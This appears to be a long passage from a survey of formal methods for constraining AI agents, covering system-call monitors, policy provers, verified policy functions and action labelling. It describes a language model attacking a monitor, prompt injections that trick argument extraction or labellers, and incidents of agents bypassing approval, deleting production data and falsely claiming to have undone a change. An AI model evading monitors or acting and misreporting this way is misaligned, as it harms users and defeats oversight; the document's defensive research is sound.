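1. It runs the command on a temporary layer over the file system, so that changes do not reach the real files.
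2. It records the command's *system calls*, the requests by which a program asks the operating system to open files, start processes or use the network. A proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. It translates the recorded calls into abstract actions. If a process has read one file and then writes to another, Isolate reports a copy. If a process prints output, Isolate reports that the language model has read every file the process opened.
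4. It passes the actions to the policy. If the policy allows them, Isolate releases the held requests and applies the file changes. Otherwise it discards them.

The translation is deliberately conservative, because system calls do not show what a process did with the data it read. For example, a search through every file on the disk counts as reading the secret ones, even if none of their contents appear in the output.

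Nobody has proved that this translation is complete. If Isolate misses a way of moving data, a file keeps a label that is too low, and the policy, applied correctly to that label, may allow an upload that leaks a secret. Sistla and colleagues tested for such gaps with a program that generates random chains of file operations for which it knows the correct actions. The program carries out each chain using randomly chosen methods, such as shell pipelines, symbolic links and direct transfers inside the kernel, then checks whether the monitor's decision and labels are right.

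They also instructed a language model to attack the monitor in ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds per task. Against the first version, 40% of attacks succeeded, partly because Isolate did not handle hard links, which give one file several names. After three iterations, no attack succeeded. However, a second language model discarded any command that Tether does not model, so the attacker could not try those routes. The team closed the gaps this attacker found, but other attackers may find more.

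### How Tether performed on recorded attacks

The main evaluation replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs, the agent did an ordinary software task, and in others it also pursued a harmful one. For comparison, Sistla and colleagues tested Auto Mode, the feature of Anthropic's coding agent in which a language model reviews each command:

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
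|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts, whose behaviour does not show on the command line. When it had the written policy, it applied the list of permitted hosts inconsistently.

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could observe and model every action. The researchers left out runs with background processes or database queries, as well as attacks that depend on content, such as inserting malicious code into a file that the agent is allowed to edit. They estimate that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs require reading the content, which no formal monitor does. Tether can intercept many of the other omitted runs by forbidding background processes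 and databases, but this also blocks harmless uses.

The team also refined the rules over several rounds by testing them on benchmark traces, and used each task's description to decide which files and hosts to permit. The false alarm rate could be higher on new tasks.

### Asking a solver about a permission change

A policy may become too narrow as an agent's work goes on, particularly if the agent works for days. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, lets an agent request more access, as NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* guide describes. When OpenShell denies a network request, it returns the details of the missing rule. The agent drafts a new rule, and a developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects it. If the developer approves it, the running sandbox loads the rule and the agent can try again.

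A developer who receives many such requests may approve one that allows more than it seems to. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, introduces a prover for this problem. It translates policies into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a solver that determines whether a formula can be true. If New(x) means that the changed policy allows action x, and Boundary(x) means that the operator's outer limit allows it, the question is whether any x satisfies

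New(x) ∧ ¬Boundary(x)

Suppose the boundary lets an agent change files only in the documentation folder of one repository, and the agent asks for write access to the whole repository. The solver finds a request that the new rule would allow but the boundary forbids, such as overwriting a deployment script, and the developer can inspect it. If the agent asks for write access only to the documentation folder, the solver proves that no such request exists. The proof covers all possible file names, which no list of test requests could.

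According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell* product page, the result applies to "modeled permissions", so it does not cover a permission that the translation into logic leaves out.

The query is about single actions. Sistla and colleagues classify OpenShell's policies as stateless, meaning that each decision ignores the agent's earlier actions. So if the boundary allows every action that the new policy allows, it also allows every sequence of those actions. But the boundary may allow a harmful sequence. An OpenShell policy that lets the agent read the inventory, write the report and upload to GitHub also allows the leak in the earlier example.

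OpenShell is adopting Cedar, an open policy language from Amazon. Raman (2026) gives two reasons in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*: comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, meaning an algorithm can always settle it, and Cedar offers a path to temporal policies, which take earlier events into account.

### From a proved policy to a safe agent

Suppose the shop proves that its policy never allows a refund before a verification. The proof applies to the agent only if Gu and Zhu's premises hold, including that every consequential action passes through the harness, which security researchers call *complete mediation*. The monitor must also label each call correctly, and the agent must not be able to change the monitor's code or stored state. Even then, the proof doesn't show that the agent is useful, since a policy that blocks every action also satisfies the property.

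### VeriGuard's verified functions and unverified inputs

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) shows how much depends on the monitor's inputs. A language model turns a safety request in ordinary language into a Python policy function and a set of formal constraints. The system looks for ambiguities in the request, runs automatically generated tests and passes the function to Nagini, a program verifier. Nagini tries to prove {C_pre} p {C_post}, which means that if the preconditions C_pre hold when the function p starts, the postconditions C_post hold when it ends. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the language model, which revises the code.

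While the agent runs, another language model call extracts the function's arguments from the agent's text. For the refund agent, the function might take one argument, *verified*, and return "deny" if it is false. Nagini can prove that the function always returns "deny" in that case. But if a customer writes "your colleague already verified me" and the language model sets *verified* to true, the function correctly returns "allow", and the unverified customer gets the money. The harness flag avoids this problem because only a successful tool call can turn it on.

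Miculicich and colleagues evaluated VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, which tests agents against injected instructions, poisoned memory and planted backdoors. Without a defence, 49.9% to 63.7% of attacks succeeded on average, depending on the language model. No attacks succeeded with VeriGuard, but none succeeded either when a language model judged each action against the safety request, without any policy code. Agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard (57.1% to 85.1%) than with the language model judge (40.2% to 68.3%).

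When the researchers added the components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the verifier, so the experiments do not show that formal verification contributed to this security. The proof might still matter for attacks outside the benchmark.

When VeriGuard only notified the agent of a violation and prompted it for a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded on average, because the agent could still go ahead, as it could after ProbGuard's warnings. When VeriGuard also blocked the tool call, the success rate fell to about zero.

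VeriGuard made no errors on a test of access to hospital databases. On Mind2Web-SC, which forbids certain users from performing certain actions on websites, it missed 1% of the violations with two of the three language models tested. A correct policy with correct inputs would have blocked them all. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to check whether the generated constraints express what the user meant, and that extracting arguments with a language model may not be enough against sophisticated attacks.

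### Whether enforcement only moves the problem

Critics can object that this view replaces the hard question of whether a model describes the agent with two others, whether the monitor detects every relevant action and whether the policy forbids the right ones.

Schneider himself raised the difficulty with mediation. His automaton prevents sending after reading only if its "send" symbol covers every means of sending, and "there might be many ways to send messages", some of them deep inside the system. Tether's limitations include examples of this problem. Linux programs can exchange data through shared memory or the io_uring interface without the read and write calls that Isolate records. A background process can continue after the tracing of its command has ended. Tether blocks the first two channels, and its policy can forbid background processes. This keeps the monitor sound as long as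 someone has thought of every such channel.

Policies are also difficult to develop. Sistla and colleagues mention that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, a system that restricts what programs on Linux may do. A policy for one agent is smaller, but it changes with each task.

Supporters of enforcement reply that monitors and policies are ordinary software, with readable code and definite rules, so the methods that fail on a language model's weights work on them. There is good evidence for this in the case of policies. Tether's seven invariants are much easier to review than its 24 rules, and a proof connects the two. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announces a similar tool, based on Z3, for its Common Expression Language. Google is concerned that AI agents now write policies and may fit them too closely to the existing tests.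 A person still has to choose the invariants, and if they miss one, the proof won't reveal the gap.

The reply is so far mostly a plan for mediation. Of the systems described here, L3M comes closest to carrying it out, because its operations on files, processes and the network cannot run without a permission token. For an agent that can run any program, a proof would need a formal description of what each system call can do with data. Sistla and colleagues describe Isolate as a "best-effort prototype". The refund agent has four tools and no shell, so its developers would have to check only the harness code that calls those tools and make sure that nothing else holds the password to the payment service.

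## The sceptical view: finite models leave out what matters in a general-purpose agent

The refund agent is easy to check because it has four tools and its harness needs to store very little. A general-purpose agent can run any program, keep notes for weeks and take on tasks its developers never considered. Sceptics doubt that they can learn much about such an agent from a finite model. One reason is that an agent that can store and reread unlimited information can behave in ways that no finite state machine reproduces. Another is that some of the requirements people care about most, such as honesty, may have no definition that a program could check.

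### How memory determines the kind of model

Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, classify agents by the memory that the harness lets them carry from one step to the next. They describe each step as a pair (a, u), where a is what the agent perceives, such as a tool's output, and u is the action it takes. An agent's possible traces then form a *formal language*, meaning a set of sequences of symbols. The type of memory determines how complex this language can be:

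| Memory | Possible traces | Equivalent machine | Is reachability decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bounded | regular | finite automaton | yes |
| a stack | context-free | finite automaton with a stack | yes |
| unlimited, readable and writable anywhere | recursively enumerable | Turing machine | no |

A stack is a list in which the agent can add, read or remove only the top item. A language is recursively enumerable if some program, given unlimited time, would list every sequence in it. Reachability is the question of whether any run leads to a given state, such as one that violates a requirement.

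The paper illustrates the classes with an agent that has to book a flight to London for under $500. It can search for flights, check a calendar and book. In the finite design, the harness stores a destination, a date and a budget, each from a limited range of values. The agent asks for whatever is missing and then books. A model checker can calculate how likely the agent is to book without the user's confirmation.

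The stack design lets the harness interrupt one task to do another. If the user wants to check the calendar first, the harness puts "check calendar" on top of "plan trip", and returns to the trip when that is done. Subtasks can contain further subtasks to any depth, so a finite automaton cannot keep track of all the open tasks.

In the unlimited design, the agent can write notes and files, reread them in any order and keep searching without a time limit. It can therefore simulate any computer program, using its files as the program's memory. A method that always determined correctly whether such an agent ever books a flight would also solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this. Several agents with finite memory have the same power if they share an unlimited store.

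The same software can fall into different classes depending on its settings. Koohestani and colleagues advise developers to choose the weakest class that can do the job. An agent that books flights, for example, does not need to keep unlimited notes.

### When a finite model matches the agent exactly

The theorem for bounded memory says that a finite automaton accepts exactly the agent's possible traces. It has several conditions:

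- The harness has finitely many control states.
- There are finitely many perceptions and actions, so a developer has to group free text and other open-ended tool arguments into finitely many kinds.
- The control state includes all stored information that can influence later decisions.
- The language model gives every transition that the harness permits a probability above zero.
- The abstraction function α has finitely many cells and is *exact for control*.

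Let next(c, a) be the set of pairs (α(c₁), u) for which an agent in concrete state c, on perceiving a, can take action u and reach state c₁. The abstraction is exact for control if, whenever α(c) = α(c′), next(c, a) = next(c′, a) for every perception a. This means that, given the same perception, all states in a cell allow the same actions, and each action can lead to the same cells.

The five-state refund model fails this test because some states in the *lookup* cell allow a refund and others do not. The two-cell model also fails because it puts open and closed conversations in the same cell. Giving closed conversations their own cell makes the model exact, as long as the language model may propose anything and the outside services may give any answer.

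Yet the two-cell model was enough to prove the shop's requirement. An exact model has the same traces as the agent, but a safety proof only needs a model that includes all of the agent's traces. Existential abstraction guarantees this for any choice of cells. The finite-state theorem therefore sets a higher standard than a sound check has to meet.

Exactness also does not guarantee a correct Markov chain, because it compares which steps are possible, not how likely they are. For example, refund conversations with and without planted text allow the same steps, but their probabilities may differ. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt acts as an additional memory, so it may influence decisions in ways the control state does not record.

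### What undecidability rules out

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, use undecidability to argue against fixed permissions. They suppose that a verifier could correctly determine, for every agent, whether it will violate its permissions. For any program M and input w, they construct an agent whose prompt tells it to simulate M on w and to delete the root directory if M stops. The verifier could then be used to decide whether any program stops, which no algorithm can do, so no such verifier can exist. They conclude that static access control cannot govern agents.

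The conclusion does not follow. Suppose the harness refuses every request to delete the root directory. The agent then never deletes it, whether or not M stops. The theorem is about predicting the behaviour of an arbitrary agent, which a permission check does not need to do because it only decides whether to allow each request as it arrives.

Shi and colleagues also object to checks that take the current context into account, because a harmless command, such as listing files, may prepare for a destructive one, and foreseeing this would require simulating the agent's entire future. But a monitor can allow the listing and block the deletion when the agent requests it. If the steps do damage only as a sequence, the monitor needs a record of earlier steps, such as Tether's security labels, but it still does not need to predict later ones.

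Undecidability rules out a method that always finishes with the correct answer, but not one that sometimes gives up or reports a violation that cannot happen. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) explains that, by Rice's theorem, every non-trivial property of what programs do is undecidable, including memory safety and whether a program can reach a given point. SLAM worked on problems of this kind and still settled over 97% of its checks on Windows drivers.

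A sound finite model exists even for an agent with unlimited memory. A model with a single cell and a loop for every action includes all the agent's traces, and splitting that cell with predicates keeps the model sound. Suppose the harness of the unlimited booking agent blocks *book* until the user presses a confirmation button. Two cells, *confirmed* and *not confirmed*, are then enough to prove that the agent never books without confirmation, whatever its notes contain.

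The dispute about memory is therefore about precision. Suppose the agent must book only flights that its notes list as refundable. A model that leaves out the notes has to include bookings of every flight, so it cannot be used to prove that the agent meets this requirement. The developer could have the harness look up the fare conditions before each booking, which would replace a fact in the notes with one that the model can represent. The sceptics are right about requirements for which nobody can find such a replacement.

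### Why a finite context window does not help much

Real agents have limited memory. A language model reads at most a fixed number of tokens at a time, its *context window*. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) shows that this makes a language model equivalent to a Markov chain with finitely many states, one for each possible context. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens, there are about Tᴷ contexts, as *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) points out. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a window of 200,000, Tᴷ is a one followed by a million zeros.

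Most of these contexts are gibberish. The paper estimates that if only b tokens can sensibly follow each token, the number falls to about T × bᴷ⁻¹. But even with b = 2, this is more than 10⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰. A safety check cannot ignore the gibberish, because an attacker may send it. The files an agent can reread add far more states, since a one-terabyte disk alone has 2 to the power of eight trillion possible contents.

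*Symbolic* model checkers, such as the one Clarke and his co-authors used on their circuit, represent whole sets of states by logical formulas, and *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026) describes how this lets them handle far larger models. But a symbolic checker needs the transitions described in a form it can analyse, and for a language model the exact description is a calculation with billions of weights.

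### Requirements that depend on meaning

*Grading the Graders* (2026) distinguishes undecidable properties of programs from claims about the open world and from subjective properties that have no correct answer. Over-approximation deals with undecidable properties but produces some false alarms. It doesn't help if nobody can define the bad states to search for.

Suppose the shop requires its agent not to deceive customers. In one conversation, the agent looks up an order, tells the customer that the refund period has ended, and closes the conversation. In another, it does the same, but the customer has three weeks left. Both traces consist of *lookup* and *close*. An automaton that reads only the names of tools must accept both conversations or reject both, so no such automaton can express the requirement.

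Adding the message and the order date to the events would separate these two cases, but it would not settle whether the agent deceives a customer by leaving something out, or whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake. A lie is usually a statement that the speaker believes to be false, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats precise definitions of an AI system's goals and beliefs as an open mathematical problem.

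Older kinds of software agent made this easier. As Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026), in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, explain, their designers stored beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, and a verifier could inspect them. Language model agents have no such records. Nieves and his co-authors propose to recover some structure from the conversation by translating each of the agent's assertions into a logical rule. The verifier combines these rules, Σ_D, with the rules of the dialogue, Σ_P, and the required properties, Σ_V. It then checks that no contradiction follows:

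Σ_P ∪ Σ_D ∪ Σ_V ⊬ ⊥

For example, the check fails if the agent asserts that q follows from p and that r follows from q, but under Σ_V r must not follow from p.

This method can find contradictions, but an agent that tells a consistent lie passes unless Σ_V contains the relevant fact. The method also depends on translating ordinary conversation into logic correctly, which Nieves and colleagues list as an open problem. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

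"Stay within the spirit of the request" is just as hard to define. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 publicly reported incidents. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. A rule requiring confirmation before any payment would have stopped this. In another, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. Removing files was part of the task, but the agent misjudged which files mattered to the family. A harness could move deleted files to a recoverable folder, which would limit the damage but would not define what counts as clutter.

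Researchers who test agents have not agreed on definitions either. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety and found that 49 state no requirements for the agent's behaviour. Another 19 give only goals with undefined terms, such as refusing anything "unsafe". None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents gives checkable rules that apply across tasks. One benchmark for sales agents contains two nearly identical questions about whether a potential customer is worth pursuing. The agent is supposed to refuse one for privacy reasons and answer the other, so no consistent rule can satisfy both.

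### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A requirement may be stated formally and still not be what anyone wanted. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for the software verification company Runtime Verification, warn that a proof covers only its own model and specification, and that either may be wrong: "The model is not the code", and "The spec is not the intent".

Language models now write many of these formal models. In one benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus cite, leading language models wrote formal models of real systems. These scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on whether they matched the code. Claude's model of part of the Etcd database passed every check, but it was essentially a copy of one from the research paper on the underlying algorithm and had little to do with Etcd.

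Their example of a bad specification starts from the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. An AI tool that translates mathematics into Lean declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never true and Lean accepts a proof of the false claim. The shop could make the same mistake by proving that a manager reviews every refund marked "high risk" when the harness never marks any, in which case the proof would be correct but managers would review no refunds.

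Such errors are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose Lean versions of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time. They don't conclude that verification is hopeless. Researchers have proved that seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines, does exactly what its specification says for every input. But this took years of expert work on the specification, which is hard to justify for an agent whose tasks change every day.

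### How many failures are simple ones

Supporters of finite models reply that in many serious failures the agent does things in the wrong order, uses a permission it should not have, or sends data to the wrong place, none of which involves subtle questions of meaning. Wang and colleagues' collection of incidents contains clear examples. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the usual two-person approval, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A Cursor coding agent used an access token issued for managing internet domains to delete the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. A coded permission check could have blocked both actions without judging the agent's intentions.

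The best evidence for this reply comes from Hong and colleagues, who went through the written requirements for three agents with narrow jobs. They counted how many requirements ordinary code could enforce, then ran GPT-5 with and without the coded checks:

| Benchmark | Enforceable requirements | Runs with a violation, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
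|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (airline bookings) | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench (in-car assistant) | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. Of these, 88 needed only simple measures, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The violation figures count only enforceable requirements, so the checks reduce them to zero by construction. The completion rates are more informative because they show that the checks did not make the agents less useful. Hong and colleagues suggest that agents can often find a permitted way to finish the task after receiving an error message.

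The remaining requirements concern tone, invented information, following a procedure, and common sense. For example, an airline agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code cannot reliably recognise an explicit request. It could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but that is a different rule, and it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

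These results do not carry over directly to general-purpose agents. A language model wrote the medical requirements, and all three agents have a limited set of tools. The 74% figure is also calculated with every requirement weighted equally, although breaking one unenforceable requirement may do more harm than breaking ten enforceable ones.

Coding agents are closer to general-purpose use. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures among problems that users reported on GitHub, and rated 326 of them high or critical. They labelled 134 as destructive operations, 100 as bypassed authorisation and 44 as leaked secrets, but also 86 as deception, 53 as fabricated evidence and 50 as false assurance. These counts can overlap because an incident can have several labels, but permission failures and misleading statements are both common.

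The labels also don't show how many failures a coded rule would have prevented. In one of the destructive operations, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during a long debugging session. Its job was to change code, so an ordinary write permission would have allowed the deletion.

Collections that cover more kinds of agent cannot settle the question either. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry*. Of these, 92 are failures without any attacker, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. They warn that the registry covers only what people disclose and does not count the runs in which nothing went wrong. For 390 of the records, the sources contain no information on how any safeguard performed. The registry therefore shows that agents cause harm without being attacked, but not how often they do so or how much of that harm coded rules would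 prevent.

One incident in Al Hasan and Biswas's collection supports both sides. A developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a live service without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the service failed to start. A harness could have enforced this instruction by rejecting every edit that alters or removes an existing line. The agent also added a library that did not work in that environment, which crashed the service. The same rule would have allowed this change because it was purely an addition. The agent then falsely said it had undone its change to the configuration file. Comparing the file with its earlier version exposes that false statement, but a general check for false statements would need a definition that nobody has.

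## Do the recorded events match what the tools really do?

Model checkers and monitors work with short labels for an agent's actions, such as *lookup* or *send email*. So a proof that the agent never does something covers its real actions only if each relevant action gets the right label.

Suppose the shop gives its refund agent a fifth tool, *adjust balance*, which corrects errors in a customer's store credit. Customers can withdraw store credit as cash, so the agent can now pay someone it has not verified. The automaton for the shop's requirement reacts only to *verify identity* and *refund*, so the search still finds no violation. This result is correct for the labels, but it does not mean that the agent pays only verified customers.

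### The condition that labels have to meet

Let a be a concrete action, meaning a tool call with its arguments, and let λ(a) be its label. Let E(ℓ) be the set of moves between abstract states that the model allows for the label ℓ. The labelling is sound if, whenever a can take the system from a concrete state s to a concrete state s′,

(h(s), h(s′)) ∈ E(λ(a))

The effects that the model assigns to a label must include every real effect of every action with that label. The abstract states must also record whatever the requirement is about, which here is whether the agent has paid an unverified customer. *Adjust balance* then violates the condition, because the tool can cause such a payment and the model has no move for it.

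As with the stubs for device drivers, an extra effect in E(ℓ) costs only precision, but a missing one can make a proof false.

Some events satisfy a requirement, so recording one that did not happen can hide a violation. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of tools with destructive effects, has a category for tools that ask the user to confirm but go ahead anyway if the user's software does not support confirmation requests. If a model of the agent labels every call to such a tool "confirmed", a checker could wrongly prove that the agent never deletes a file without consent. A sound label has to allow for both possibilities, that the user confirmed the call and that the tool went ahead without confirmation.

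### Narrow and open-ended tools

The *refund* tool easily meets the condition. Its arguments determine which customer gets money and how much, but the tool always has the same kind of effect. A developer can confirm this by reading a short piece of code.

A shell is different, because the same tool can list a folder, delete it or send it to a stranger. A browser is harder still, because a click may open a page or place an order, depending on a website whose code the developer does not control.

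Agents do cause such effects with tools they are allowed to use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. The known cases had minimal real-world impact. A label such as "use the web" would cover all of these actions, as well as reading a news article.

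Listing the forbidden effects does not reliably solve the problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions in one of these tests prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions" in general.

### Three ways to label an open-ended tool

A developer can base the label on the tool alone, on the tool and its arguments, or on the effects that the harness observes:

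| Basis of the label | When it is sound | Precision for a shell |
|---|---|---|
| the tool alone | if the model assumes the worst the tool can do | low, because every command counts as the most dangerous one |
| the tool and its arguments | if the analysis covers everything the arguments can cause | high for simple commands, low for scripts |
| the observed effects | if the harness detects every relevant effect and can still undo it | high |

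*When Neither Side Confirms* takes the first approach to shells. Its rules classify a tool as destructive if it deletes, overwrites, publishes, pays or runs arbitrary commands. A shell therefore counts as destructive even if the agent only uses it to list files. If the refund agent had a shell, a model built this way would include an unverified payment through the shell, so no search could prove the shop's requirement.

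A sandbox can make the worst case less severe. If the operating system keeps every command inside one folder and away from the network, the label "run a command" needs to cover only changes to that folder. Commands then can't reach the payment service, so the proof holds again. The developer has to trust the sandbox instead of analysing each command.

The second approach requires the harness to interpret commands. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) does this to study what coding agents spend their effort on. Its program splits each command line into parts, drops those that only change the folder or set a variable, and assigns up to two of 18 labels. For example, a command that contains a short Python test script gets one label for writing a test and another for running it.

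This is reasonable for a study of costs but would be unsound for a safety check. Changing the folder determines which files a later "delete everything here" command removes. A limit of two labels could also hide the third effect of a command that reads a file, changes it and sends it away. If a command runs a script, the command's text may not show what the script does, so a sound analysis has to read the script or assume the worst case.

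A harness can also check where the arguments came from instead of what they contain. *SPA* (2026) checks an agent's plan before the agent carries it out and gives every value a security label. A tool call gets the join of its arguments' labels, so one argument from an untrusted source is enough to reject the call. The plan may send untrusted text to a separate language model that has no tools, but the answer keeps the text's label, so soundness does not depend on that model resisting an attack.

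Tether takes the third approach by inferring actions from system calls. This prevents harm only if the harness can hold back or undo the effects, and it cannot recall an email once it is sent. Observing effects is mainly useful for enforcing a policy. It does not simplify a check before deployment, because the model still has to include every effect that the harness might later observe.

### Labels supplied with the tools

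Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that already supports labels for tools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a tool's developer can add four of these labels, called hints: whether the tool only reads data, whether its actions are irreversible, whether repeating a call changes anything further, and whether the tool interacts with outside services.

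The hints are optional, and developers often leave them out. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 98,291 tools on servers in the official MCP registry and found that 26.0% had no hints at all. Another 39.9% had all four hints, set to the same combination of values. Many of these values may be unconsidered defaults, and the study concludes that a hint's presence "says little about whether it was chosen". The study did not call any tools, so it could not check how often the hints were right. In a different sample of 1,856 tools, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found hints on only 325, or about 18%.

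A harness that treats every missing hint as the worst case stays sound, but it may block a lot of harmless work. A wrong hint is more dangerous than a missing one, because a harness that relies on it may run a destructive tool without asking for approval.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes making labels compulsory and extending them to data. In its example, a calendar agent can list events, update an event and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. Nobody attacked the agent, and every tool did what its name suggests. A harmless notification would produce the same sequence of *list*, *update*, *send*, so labels for the tools alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

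Under the proposal, every MCP server would have to provide at least three kinds of label:

- the tool's capabilities, such as read-only or execute
- the confidentiality of the data
- whether the tool's output is verified or untrusted

A rule could then stop private data from reaching any tool that writes to an outside service. A label can also be "unsure", in which case the harness asks the user. This keeps the labelling sound when nobody knows the right label, but the user has to answer an extra question.

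Doshi and colleagues choose rules by starting from the losses people want to avoid and working backwards to the behaviour that could cause them. For the calendar agent, this produces two rules: no email may contain data that is private from its recipient, and each update must be directly followed by one email to every attendee.

The first rule is difficult to enforce because the whole calendar enters the language model's context when the agent lists events, so any later email might contain any part of it. The strictest policy bans email after listing, but then the agent couldn't notify anyone of a change it made after checking the calendar. Doshi and colleagues suggest that the harness could instead hide unrelated events before the model writes the email, though it would then have to identify those events correctly.

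Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a model in Alloy, a language with a tool that searches all traces up to a fixed length. The search quickly found a leak of private data without the policies but none with them, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants with the policies in place. This result does not cover longer traces, and it assumes the labels are correct, so an appointment wrongly labelled "public" would pass. They expect a company's own tools to have trustworthy labels, but think that tools from an open market would need trusted vendors or certification. They mention checking labels against a tool's code only as a future possibility.

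### When a language model assigns the labels

Writing rules for every command is tedious, so some systems leave some or all of the labelling to a language model. The cost study uses one for any step containing a command that its rules do not recognise. ATLAS, the system that learned how an agent attacks Linux machines, uses one for every label. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' program queries the model again if its output has the wrong format, but this does not catch a wrong label in the right format.

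The categories may also describe something other than effects. ATLAS labels partly record how useful a command's output was to the attacker, so two commands with the same label may change the machine in different ways. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which predicts agent failures from partial runs, groups events into classes such as "read" and "write". Its "read" class includes turns in which the agent takes in a request, and its "write" class includes both tool actions and some replies. A rule that the agent must read a record before changing it could therefore count as satisfied even if the agent never opened the record. For properties about tools, PrefixGuard uses the recorded calls and replies instead.

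Language models can label simple facts well. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) uses them to decide whether individual propositions in temporal rules are true, and calls them "very effective" at this. The errors in Lean4Agent's conditions (about 2.5%) and the violations that VeriGuard missed (1% in some tests) suggest roughly how common the remaining errors are, but neither figure measures how often a language model mislabels a shell command.

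If the language model mislabels even a small share of actions, a proof can only limit the probability of a violation instead of ruling one out. Suppose the policy is correct, so a violation can occur only if the model mislabels an action. If a run has at most n relevant actions and each has a probability of at most m of being mislabeled, the probability of a violation is at most n × m, even if the errors are related. For 20 actions and an error rate of 0.5%, the bound is 10%.

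Overall accuracy can hide how often the language model labels dangerous actions as harmless, which is the error rate that matters here. If one command in 100 is destructive, a program that labels every command harmless is 99% accurate and misses every destructive one. An average is also a poor guide to performance against an attacker, who can keep rewriting a command until it gets the wrong label. For example, the attacker might add a false comment that a script only reads files. The coding guide in *When Neither Side Confirms* requires whoever labels the tools to treat source code as untrusted and ignore any instructions in it, but a language model may not always comply.

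### Behaviour that the sample does not contain

The second view's models are learned from recorded runs, so they can lack a rare behaviour that never appears in those runs, even if every recorded action is labelled correctly. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, calculates how likely this is for a related kind of model.

A *code world model* is a program that a language model writes to simulate an environment. A planner uses the program to choose its actions, but the program must first pass an acceptance test by reproducing every transition in a sample from the real environment.

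In one experiment, the environment is a cart on a track. There is a small reward on the left and a larger one far to the right, behind a wall that stops the cart. The acceptance test uses N runs with random actions. If r is the probability that a random run hits the wall, the probability that none of the N independent runs does so is

(1 − r)ᴺ

In that case, a program without the wall passes the test perfectly. Moving the wall further away makes r smaller, and the law then gives these probabilities of missing it:

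| Wall position | r | N = 20 | N = 40 | N = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.97% | 19% | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 4.39% | 41% | 17% | 2.8% |
| 8 | 1.14% | 79% | 63% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.24% | 95% | 91% | 82% |

The omission does not become less harmful as r shrinks. With the wall at position 8, a planner whose program omitted the wall drove into it in all 20 test episodes, because the program predicted a large reward on the other side. The planner's average return was 0.02, compared with 17.77 when it used a correct program.

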